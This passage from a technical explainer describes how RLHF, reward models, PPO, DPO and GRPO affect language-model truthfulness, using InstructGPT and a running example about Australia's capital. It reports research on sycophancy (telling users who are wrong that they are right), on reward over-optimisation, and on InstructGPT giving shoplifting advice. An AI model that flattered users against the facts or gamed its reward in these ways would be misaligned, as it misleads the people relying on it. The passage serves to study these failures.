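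Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, estimated how much factual errors affect people's overall judgements. One group of crowdworkers used their own criteria to rate 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models, from 1 to 5. A second group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating the most. Factual errors and misreadings of the source material lowered it far less. A reward learned from ratings like these would discourage models from declining to answer more strongly than from making things up, while methods such as Recall Rewrite try to teach the opposite.

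The crowdworkers also found factual errors hard to judge. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. To test their judgements, the researchers included some texts written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these, although a mismatched prompt does not make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence how they judge the details. They also found that people were particularly likely to miss errors in assertive answers.

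### From answers people can check to answers they can't

A developer might get around the raters' limits by training the reward model only on comparisons that people can judge reliably, hoping it will learn to prefer true answers in general. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Generalization Analogies*, using reward models built from Meta's LLaMA models. They trained a reward model on pairs of good and bad answers of one kind and tested it on pairs of another kind, for 69 such combinations.

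Many results looked encouraging. After training on Python programming problems, the model with 30 billion weights picked the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then tested cases where a good answer differs from what people tend to write or want. A model trained on general instructions and exam questions did poorly on TruthfulQA, where it favoured common misconceptions. It also preferred blatantly disobedient answers when the prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. Yet reward models tended to prefer an accurate answer even when an instruction explicitly asked for an inaccurate one, so they had not learned to consistently follow instructions or to consistently favour accurate answers.

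The reward models' choices resembled those of a much simpler rule, which picks the answer the base model rates as more probable. Across the tests, the 30-billion-weight reward model agreed with this rule 70% of the time but chose the correct answer only 66% of the time. Because a reward model starts out as a language model, it may favour imitative falsehoods when its training examples leave the standard unclear. These falsehoods can therefore enter training a second time.

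The researchers doubt that probability itself is the cue. When they trained reward models on examples that mostly broke the rule, the models' success no longer tracked the success of the rule. They suggest instead that features common in web text, such as an agreeable persona, are easier to learn in training, but they call the evidence for this weak.

Larger models did better on the ordinary tests, but on average they did no better on the ones designed to expose such failures. Small changes to the training data often helped a great deal. For most combinations, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples of the test kind completely changed the result, including on one test of sycophancy. A developer can therefore fix a known failure with a few examples, but this is little help with falsehoods nobody has noticed. The team also tried methods that read the network's internal activity,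 but the best of these scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 hardest combinations.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were weak by current standards, the training sets were tiny compared with InstructGPT's, and ChatGPT had written many of the examples. Newer work suggests the difficulty remains. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the accurate answer out of four. Some of the inaccurate answers contain mistakes a language model made without being told to, and others contain subtle errors it was instructed to make. Reward models were worse at rejecting the uninstructed mistakes, which are the kind that mostly occur in training.

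Part of the trouble is that the reward depends on superficial features as well as factual accuracy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a way to reduce reward models' bias toward particular formatting. Language models trained on the corrected preferences did better on TruthfulQA in three of four settings. This is modest evidence, because a classifier can solve much of TruthfulQA from surface features.

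### When the judge is a model

An AI judge can compare far more answers than a team of contractors, and on most subjects it has stored more facts than they know. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, used one in *Constitutional AI* to replace human judgements of harm. They wrote a constitution of roughly ten short principles. A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful advice, criticised its answers against one of the principles, and rewrote them. In one example, its first answer recommended an app for hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the rewritten answer advised against hacking. The team fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers, then used it to produce two answers to each new prompt. A language model chose the better answer according to one of the principles, and these choices became training data for the reward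 model.

People still supplied all the comparisons for helpfulness. An ordinary factual question raises no issue of harm, so the original method would not have changed the half-point gap in favour of Sydney. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) reports a later experiment in which the AI judge considered what was good for humanity, but people again supplied the helpfulness data.

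More recent principles address facts, often as part of a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for grading an answer. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) includes one that makes accuracy "the gatekeeper", so any answer with an invented date, event or source ranks below an answer without one, whatever their style or length. For a question about the main ingredient of chocolate, the answer "cocoa beans" should rank above a long essay that adds coconut oil. This reverses the priorities of InstructGPT's training data. But under the same principle, the judge must also check technical claims for plausibility, and without a source to consult, it can rely only on its own stored knowledge.

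Like a human rater, the judge can reward only the truths it recognises. This hardly matters for Canberra, because any current model has stored the fact. It matters more for the obscure facts that even GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro often failed to recall in Calderon and colleagues' tests. If the judge and the model in training share a mistaken belief, the judge will reward the mistake. This would encourage honesty, because the rewarded statement matches the model's belief, but it would not improve accuracy. A judge trained on human ratings also inherits the raters' biases, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out.

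Having a second model check the first one's labels still leaves errors. For the factual part of *RewardBench 2*, GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate, Claude Sonnet 3.7 checked the result, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 20 of the remaining items that a statistical method had flagged as suspicious. About half were mislabelled, including some in which the supposedly accurate answer contained fabrications. The error rate of the whole benchmark should be much lower, because the audit looked only at suspicious items.

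Developers can also give the judge verified answers, but these are expensive to obtain. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut the number of verified answers needed by more than half. The theorem covers measuring models, not training them, but developers of the most capable models face the same shortage of better judges. A judge given the verified answer can still be wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes cases in which the judge's own knowledge leads it to the wrong verdict even though the correct answer is in its prompt.

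Anthropic now combines human and AI judgements. In January 2026, it published a new constitution that explains the reasons for its principles. It said that its Claude models use the document to produce training data, including rankings of responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes training toward the constitution's values and also says that the company uses crowd workers for "preference selection". Neither document's account of training gives the shares of human and AI judgements.

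Some researchers add factual checks to the training signal. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) labels each answer true or false and, when the preferred answer in a pair is the false one, swaps the two so that the true answer is preferred. In the Canberra example, the 62% of choices that went to Sydney would then count as votes for Canberra, as long as the label is right.

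Other methods reward a model for each claim that a source supports, which gives the model new ways to score well without being more useful. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared several of them. One method's reward rose with the number of claims that were true but irrelevant to the question, and another's favoured short answers. A third checked facts against Wikipedia pages, which it looked up by title. Open-ended questions don't come with a title, so the factual check contributed nothing to the reward for those questions.

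## How does reinforcement learning change the answers?

Developers use the reward model's scores to change what the language model writes, repeating the same steps in a loop. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, and the reward model scores the answer. An algorithm then makes that answer more likely if the score was higher than expected, or less likely if it was lower. The language model therefore trains on its own answers, and nobody has to write a better one for it to copy.

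Ouyang and colleagues ran this loop on about 31,000 customer prompts in the third stage of InstructGPT's training. The model wrote 256,000 answers, about eight per prompt, in 500 batches. The team started from an SFT model trained for 2 epochs with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in, rather than from the SFT model it had trained for 16 epochs.

### InstructGPT's objective

The loop searches for the policy π that maximises

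average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ × average of log π(z).

The first average is over prompts x and the answers y that the current policy generates for them. The second is over passages z from GPT-3's original training text. π₀ is a frozen copy of the SFT model from the start of the loop.

The reward r(x, y) pulls the policy toward answers that raters would probably prefer. The term with β is the KL penalty, which takes points away from an answer that has become more probable than it was at the start. Averaged over answers, it equals β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

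KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

The penalty is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. The reward model learned mostly from answers by SFT models, so its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers become less like those. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the answers varied and stops the policy from settling on a single high-scoring one. InstructGPT used a mild penalty, with β at 0.02, so an answer that had become ten times as probable lost only about 0.05 points.

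The term with γ rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Without it, reinforcement learning made the models worse at several standard tests. On SQuAD 2.0, a test of reading comprehension, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3 before any fine-tuning. After SFT and reinforcement learning, it scored 43.7 without this term and 59.9 with it. Strengthening the KL penalty instead, by multiplying β by 100 in a smaller model, did not eliminate the declines and sharply reduced the reward.

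### How PPO changes the probabilities

The algorithm in InstructGPT's loop was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had developed for simulated robots and Atari games. It builds on a simple estimate of how to change the weights:

average of A × ∇log π(token | text so far).

SFT uses the gradient ∇log π to make a demonstration's tokens more probable. Reinforcement learning applies the same gradient to the model's own answer, multiplied by the advantage A, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. The model learns to imitate its answer when A is positive and to avoid it when A is negative.

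The expectation comes from a value function, a second network that takes the text so far and predicts the score the answer will get. Ouyang and colleagues started theirs as a copy of the reward model. If it predicts 1.0 for a prompt and the answer scores 1.5, the advantage is roughly 0.5. If it predicts 2.0 for another prompt, an answer with the same score has an advantage of roughly -0.5.

Since the estimate holds only near the policy that wrote the answers, a large step can ruin the model. PPO limits this by clipping. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. PPO maximises the average of

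min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where clip replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest end of it. InstructGPT used an ε of 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.30, training has no further incentive to raise it once it reaches 0.36. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower it ends at 0.24. When an update has moved a token in the wrong direction, the minimum leaves the full gradient in place so that training can correct it. On seven simulated robot tasks, where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all.

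Clipping limits how far each update can move the policy from the version that generated the latest batch, but over 500 batches the policy can still move very far from the SFT model. The KL penalty limits this total change by comparing the policy with the SFT model directly.

### The ideal solution

Without the γ term, the best possible policy has an exact formula. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

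Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))].

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)]).

The expression in square brackets is not a probability distribution, because it does not add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), turns it into one:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The quantity to maximise then becomes

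β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is zero when its two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π = π\*. Each answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β).

In the Canberra example, the model after SFT answers a user who suggests Sydney with Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney 30%, and the reward model scores Sydney half a point higher. The new odds of Sydney against Canberra are

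(0.3 / 0.7) × exp(0.5 / β).

At β = 1, the exponential is 1.65, and the probability of answering Canberra falls from 70% to about 59%. At β = 0.1, the exponential is 148, and the probability falls to about 1.5%. About 985 of every 1,000 users who suggest Sydney would then read that they are right, although 38% of raters preferred the correction.

The value of β strongly affects how much the ideal policy amplifies the raters' preferences. The raters chose Sydney over Canberra by 0.62 to 0.38, or 1.63 to 1. At β = 1, the ideal policy multiplies the model's odds of choosing Sydney over Canberra by 1.63. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.63¹⁰. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out.

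A more confident starting model resists better, up to a point.

| β | Canberra, starting from 70% | Canberra, starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 40% |
| 0.02 | practically 0% | practically 0% |

Real reward models often favour agreement too. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement became more common on these prompts and less common on the others, so the gap in average reward predicted the direction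 of the change. However, they prove that when β is small, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh a higher average score for the corrections.

### Why real training stops short

Real models don't favor higher-scoring answers as strongly as the formula predicts. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the formula implies that a model would virtually always choose an answer that consistently scores half a point higher than the alternative. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO approaches the formula only if it runs almost to convergence on a network flexible enough to represent the solution. InstructGPT wrote about eight answers per prompt during training, far too few for the probabilities to settle.

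The formula also treats every prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. If raters preferred the correction when users got other capitals wrong, the updates from those prompts would work against the shift to Sydney. The example has only two answers with fixed scores, while real answers also differ in length, tone and detail, and most of the variation in reward may come from those differences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) likewise warns that the change in odds at the ideal optimum may differ from the change in a trained model.

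The formula is still a good guide to the direction of change, and more training or a smaller β brings the policy closer to it. Another reason to stop training early is that the reward model's scores eventually become a poor measure of answer quality.

### Over-optimising the reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training pushes a learned reward too high. Asking people to judge every stage would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this "gold" model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the results. They then optimised language models against these smaller reward models and tracked the gold model's score.

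The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score after reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. For best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, the curve was d(a − bd). It peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the answers are no better than at the start. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but did not over-optimise more.

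The KL penalty made training settle at a smaller distance from the starting model, much as stopping early would have done, but it did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In a simplified model where the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

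s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s lies only about s√(2 log n) above the average. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the true reward any further. The gain grows very slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 11%.

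The team tested this with a 70-billion-weight gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve fitted very well, although plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, not reinforcement learning, and the gold model again stood in for people.

The shift to Sydney is a separate problem from over-optimisation, because in that case the reward model correctly predicts the raters' choices. A gold model that shared the raters' preference for agreement would have scored the shift as an improvement.

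### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the ideal policy makes the separate reward model unnecessary. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so no one can compute it in practice. But the Bradley-Terry formula for raters' choices uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. If raters preferred answer w to answer l, the reward model's loss turns into a loss for the policy itself:

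L = −log σ(β log(π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − β log(π(l | x) / π₀(l | x))).

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers collect comparisons once and minimise the loss by ordinary gradient descent, as in SFT. DPO drops the reward model, the value function and the sampling of new answers during training. It keeps the frozen starting model and β, which is 0.1 by default in the DPO paper.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The update is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the two answers more strongly in the wrong order. Without this weighting, the model's summaries degenerated into long repetitions of the word "when". DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue in tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

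The DPO paper opens with the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a model should know about but not repeat in half its answers. DPO does not prevent this if the raters believe the misconception. If they choose Sydney 62% of the time, the loss is lowest when the implied rewards differ by about 0.5, which at β = 0.1 again leaves Canberra with a probability of about 1.5%. The result can be even worse with little data. If the pair appears only once, with Sydney preferred, the loss keeps falling as Canberra's probability approaches zero, and only the end of training or the effect of other examples stops the decline.

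Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that drop the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results too.

### Rewards from checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can replace the reward model. It checks the final answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution, or runs tests on a piece of code, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

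A common algorithm for it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the value function with a comparison between answers. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, and the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose a program checks ten answers to the question about Australia, and seven give Canberra. The mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.65 and each wrong one gets −1.53. Training then makes the model more likely to answer Canberra, whatever the user suggested. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy would produce Sydney about once in 50,000 answers.

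The methods differ in what they need during training:

| Method | Networks besides the policy | New answers during training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned reward | Starting model, reward model, value function | Yes |
| DPO | Starting model | No |
| GRPO with a program as checker | Starting model | Yes, many per prompt |

GRPO can also use a learned reward. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits it with bringing the model closer to human preferences and raising its test scores. The source of the reward therefore matters more for truth than the algorithm does. Shapira and colleagues similarly distinguish a checker that favours wrong answers, which someone has specified badly, from a learned reward that favours agreement, which may accurately record what raters chose.

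Checking requires a known answer, which most of the writing and brainstorming that InstructGPT's customers asked for doesn't have. It also favors guessing whenever abstaining earns the same zero as a mistake. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. GRPO would therefore have had nothing to reinforce on the 9% of questions in *Inside-Out* that the models never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts.

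### Combining the methods

Developers now usually combine these methods. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical sequence as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, often with GRPO, but the order can vary. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a model with about a billion weights that first learned to match a larger model's output probabilities, then went through one epoch of DPO, and then reinforcement learning. Long runs of reinforcement learning became unstable because the team used a high learning rate, so they inserted short stages of SFT. They found SFT useful for adding specific information, but warn that it can pull the model away from the kind of text it would write itself.

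Each stage in such a sequence starts from the probabilities left by the previous one. If DPO has reduced the probability of "Canberra" to 1.5%, a later stage with a checker could in principle restore it. But 88% of the time, a group of eight answers would contain no "Canberra", and the model would learn nothing from that group. The training set would also have to include the question with a user who gets the answer wrong.

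### Forgetting and generalisation

Reinforcement learning usually damages a model's earlier abilities less than SFT does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models trained with each method that performed about equally well on a new task. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept significantly more of their earlier knowledge and skills. How much a model forgot depended on the KL divergence between its new policy and the base model's, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning tended to find a solution close to the base model, while SFT could end up arbitrarily far from it.

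The reason may be that, under the formula for the ideal policy, two answers with the same reward keep their old ratio, since both probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. If a model writes "It is Canberra." six times as often as "Canberra." and a checker accepts both, ideal reinforcement learning makes both more common and leaves the ratio at six to one. SFT on the demonstration "Australia's capital city is Canberra." instead shifts probability to a sentence the model hardly ever wrote, even though its own answers were just as correct.

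*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that models forgot less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, across several tasks, model families and sizes. This was mainly because reinforcement learning trains on on-policy data, which means text sampled from the current model. The KL penalty and the method of estimating advantages mattered less. This is consistent with the InstructGPT results, where a KL penalty 100 times larger did not restore the lost test scores.

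SFT can gain some of the same benefit if its training text resembles the model's own. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reviews several such methods. In one, a copy of the model that is given the demonstration guides the answers of a copy that isn't, which reduces forgetting without using a reward. According to the review, comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning depend on the exact loss and on which answers each method trains the model to match.

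On-policy data may also help models generalise to new kinds of problem. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) modifies SFT so that the model samples candidates for each token and earns a reward when one matches the demonstration. The paper reports better generalisation than with ordinary SFT and attributes it to the sampling. *DeepSeekMath* also reports gains outside the training domain during reinforcement learning.

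Reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting, as InstructGPT's lower performance on SQuAD shows. Its reward came from preferences about every kind of request, which may have changed the policy more than a narrow task would. But a model can also give false answers without forgetting. On prompts where the user suggests Sydney, lowering the probability of answering Canberra from 70% to 1.5% requires a KL divergence of only 1.1, and the reward for those prompts does not favor changing the answer to a neutral question. The model could therefore tell nearly every user who suggests Sydney that they are right, while still answering Canberra when nobody suggests another city.

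## Did InstructGPT become more truthful than GPT-3?

InstructGPT was generally more truthful than GPT-3 on both measures Ouyang and colleagues used. On TruthfulQA, human judges found only a small gain, and the smallest model was slightly less truthful. On tasks where the answer should come from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3, but a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning did so even less often.

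### What people preferred

The team trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights and tested them on about 3,200 prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. Contractors judged answers from plain GPT-3, from GPT-3 with a prefix that encouraged it to follow instructions, from models after SFT alone, and from models after RLHF. Two authors each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 to find a prefix, and the team kept the one whose answers the reward model scored highest. The team trained RLHF models with and without the extra term that rewards predicting GPT-3's original training text. InstructGPT is the version with this pretraining term.

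Among models with 175 billion weights, contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, to GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time, and to the SFT model 73% of the time. They preferred it to the models tuned on the public collections FLAN and T0 in 78% and 79% of comparisons, respectively. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. The RLHF stage for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

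Much of this preference probably reflects whether the model attempted the task at all. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 post that announced the models, gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 continued with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the big bang. InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon and took pictures. Prompts written for instruction-following models put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team also tested prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results were similar. But an answer can win such a comparison by being more useful, even if it is no more accurate.

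Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the result doesn't depend on the tastes of the original group. But both groups came from the same two hiring services. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. The customers were not typical either, since OpenAI had admitted most of them from a waiting list that started with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the models to this particular set of people and do not claim it was the right one. They add that customers' wishes can conflict with those of the people who use their products, for example when a company wants a model that keeps users on its platform for as long as possible.

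### Invented content

The InstructGPT researchers wanted their models to be honest, but they measured truthfulness instead because they considered the model "a big black box" whose beliefs they could not infer. They used two measures, which they acknowledged cover only a small part of truthfulness.

One measure was how often the models hallucinated on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article or answering questions about it, where the answer should only contain information from the prompt. These tasks made up about 12% of the test prompts. Contractors marked whether each answer contained invented information. According to the paper, 41% of GPT-3's answers did, compared with 21% of InstructGPT's.

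This comparison leaves out the SFT model. OpenAI's post includes it, with results combined across the three model sizes:

| Model | Closed-domain answers with invented content |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% |
| SFT alone | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% |

The post's figure for InstructGPT is somewhat lower than the paper's 21%, and neither document explains the difference. The InstructGPT models invented content more than twice as often as the SFT models by either figure. The improvement over GPT-3 therefore can't be credited to learning from preferences, because imitating demonstrations had already produced a larger improvement.

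The SFT models may have invented less partly because they wrote less. Most of their training set consisted of prompts the contractors had made up themselves, for which the demonstrations averaged only 38 tokens, and a short summary has less room for additions. The authors suggest very short or degenerate answers as a possible reason for another result, the SFT models' low toxicity. RLHF then trained the models on the judgements of contractors who had put helpfulness above truthfulness, which could have favoured fuller answers with more mistakes. The paper does not compare hallucination rates for answers of equal length, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from length rather than a greater tendency to invent.

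The difference in hallucination may also come partly from the starting point, since the team did not begin reinforcement learning from the SFT models used in this comparison. Although InstructGPT made things up more often on one kind of prompt, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest SFT model in almost three-quarters of comparisons across all kinds of prompt.

A low hallucination rate on these tasks also doesn't show that a model is truthful about the world. If a customer asks for a summary of an article that gives Sydney as Australia's capital, a summary that repeats the mistake contains no invented content, while one that silently corrects it to Canberra adds information missing from the article. The measure also excludes factual questions that customers asked without supplying a text, which made up about 12% of the prompts in the reward model's data.

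### A small gain on TruthfulQA

The second measure was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The first version of Ouyang and colleagues' paper reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but the peer-reviewed version says only "more often". Both versions describe the improvement found by human judges as small but statistically significant. Without the questions that the benchmark's creators had selected because GPT-3 failed them, the improvement was a couple of percentage points smaller but still significant.

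The automatic scores, which come from models trained to grade the answers, look much more impressive. Two of TruthfulQA's creators, Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, pointed out to the team that these scores overstated the gains from RLHF. They are still useful for comparing the kinds of training, because the paper gives them for every model. With a prompt containing six example questions and answers, the percentages were:

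| Model | 1.3B: truthful | 1.3B: truthful and informative | 175B: truthful | 175B: truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 31.2 | 19.3 | 28.4 | 25.1 |
| SFT alone | 32.4 | 26.7 | 51.5 | 27.1 |
| RLHF without the pretraining term | 54.6 | 52.4 | 75.5 | 75.2 |
| InstructGPT | 29.7 | 28.5 | 71.2 | 68.9 |

SFT made the largest model truthful much more often, but nearly all of the gain came from answers that weren't informative. RLHF raised both the share of answers that were truthful and the share that were truthful and informative. RLHF therefore did better than SFT here, but SFT did better on closed-domain tasks, so neither method is more truthful in general.

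The exception was the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size when people judged the answers. The automatic scores suggest that the pretraining term is a likely cause. The small RLHF model was truthful on 54.6% of the questions without the term and 29.7% with it, slightly below GPT-3's score. The term rewards the model for predicting web text, which is where imitative falsehoods come from. The authors warn that mixing in such text may make undesirable behaviour more likely if the text contains it. The term lowered the larger models' scores much less.

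The team also told the models to answer "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. They report that the RLHF models then tended to give true but uninformative answers instead of confident falsehoods, and did this better than GPT-3. The automatic scores only partly support this. When the instruction came before the six examples, the largest RLHF model without the pretraining term went from 75.5% truthful to 94.4%, while the share of its answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 75.2% to 58.8%. But the largest InstructGPT went from 71.2% truthful to 61.0%.

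Later evaluations separate mistakes from abstentions more clearly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two newer models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The first answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The second answered 22% correctly but only 26% incorrectly, because it abstained on 52%.

### The alignment tax

RLHF also made the models worse at some standard tests, a cost that the authors call an alignment tax. They worried that developers would avoid a method that made models safer but less capable. Besides SQuAD 2.0, the losses affected DROP, which asks questions that require reasoning over a passage, translation from French, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. The scores of the 175-billion-weight models, all out of 100, were:

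| Test | GPT-3 | SFT alone | RLHF without the pretraining term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with worked examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The pretraining term recovered most of the loss on translation and lifted HellaSwag above GPT-3's score. It barely helped on DROP without worked examples, where the model with SFT alone already showed most of the decline. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the SFT model matched GPT-3 on DROP and InstructGPT came close. InstructGPT also matched GPT-3 on SQuAD with examples, scoring 69.9 to GPT-3's 69.8. Examples in a prompt can't restore an ability that training has erased, so much of the apparent loss must have been a change in how the models responded to questions without examples.

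In small models, the pretraining term seems to have preserved performance on standard tests but reduced truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues chose the term's strength using the reward and performance on DROP and SQuAD, and did not use TruthfulQA.

### False premises and other untested conflicts

The paper lists several simple mistakes that the largest InstructGPT still made, such as sometimes accepting a false premise. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that "some experts believe" a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, and offered two more theories before adding that no hard scientific evidence supports any of them. GPT-3's answer, which described the taste of enlightenment, was no better. The authors suspect that the training set contained too few prompts with false premises for the model to learn to reject them.

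InstructGPT also hedged on questions with a fairly clear answer, such as what happens when a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin. It did worse when a request combined several conditions, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. The authors chose these prompts to illustrate the problems and did not measure how common they were. They expected that collecting training examples designed to make the model fail would greatly reduce both the hedging and the acceptance of false premises.

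"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" says that perhaps the models' most serious weakness was that they usually did what the user asked, even when it could cause harm. When a prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. GPT-3 only continued with questions such as how to get away with murder. Asked to complete sentences in the most biased and offensive language possible, the largest InstructGPT received an average toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. Asked to be respectful, it scored 0.20 and GPT-3 0.23. Training had made the model follow both kinds of instruction more closely. The researchers allowed it to give dishonest answers when a user requested them, and warned that such models could make convincing misinformation easier to produce.

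The question about socks comes closest to encouraging a model to contradict what it knows. But the team did not separately ask InstructGPT whether people should eat socks, so the model may have answered dishonestly or just misunderstood the question. TruthfulQA scores don't distinguish between these explanations either.

None of the evaluations tested whether the model would deny a fact it knew when pressured to. To test this, the team would have had to ask each question neutrally to establish what the model believed, then ask it again under pressure. InstructGPT could have invented content half as often as GPT-3 and still have named Sydney as Australia's capital whenever a user suggested it.

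## Does fine-tuning change what a model knows, or only what it says?

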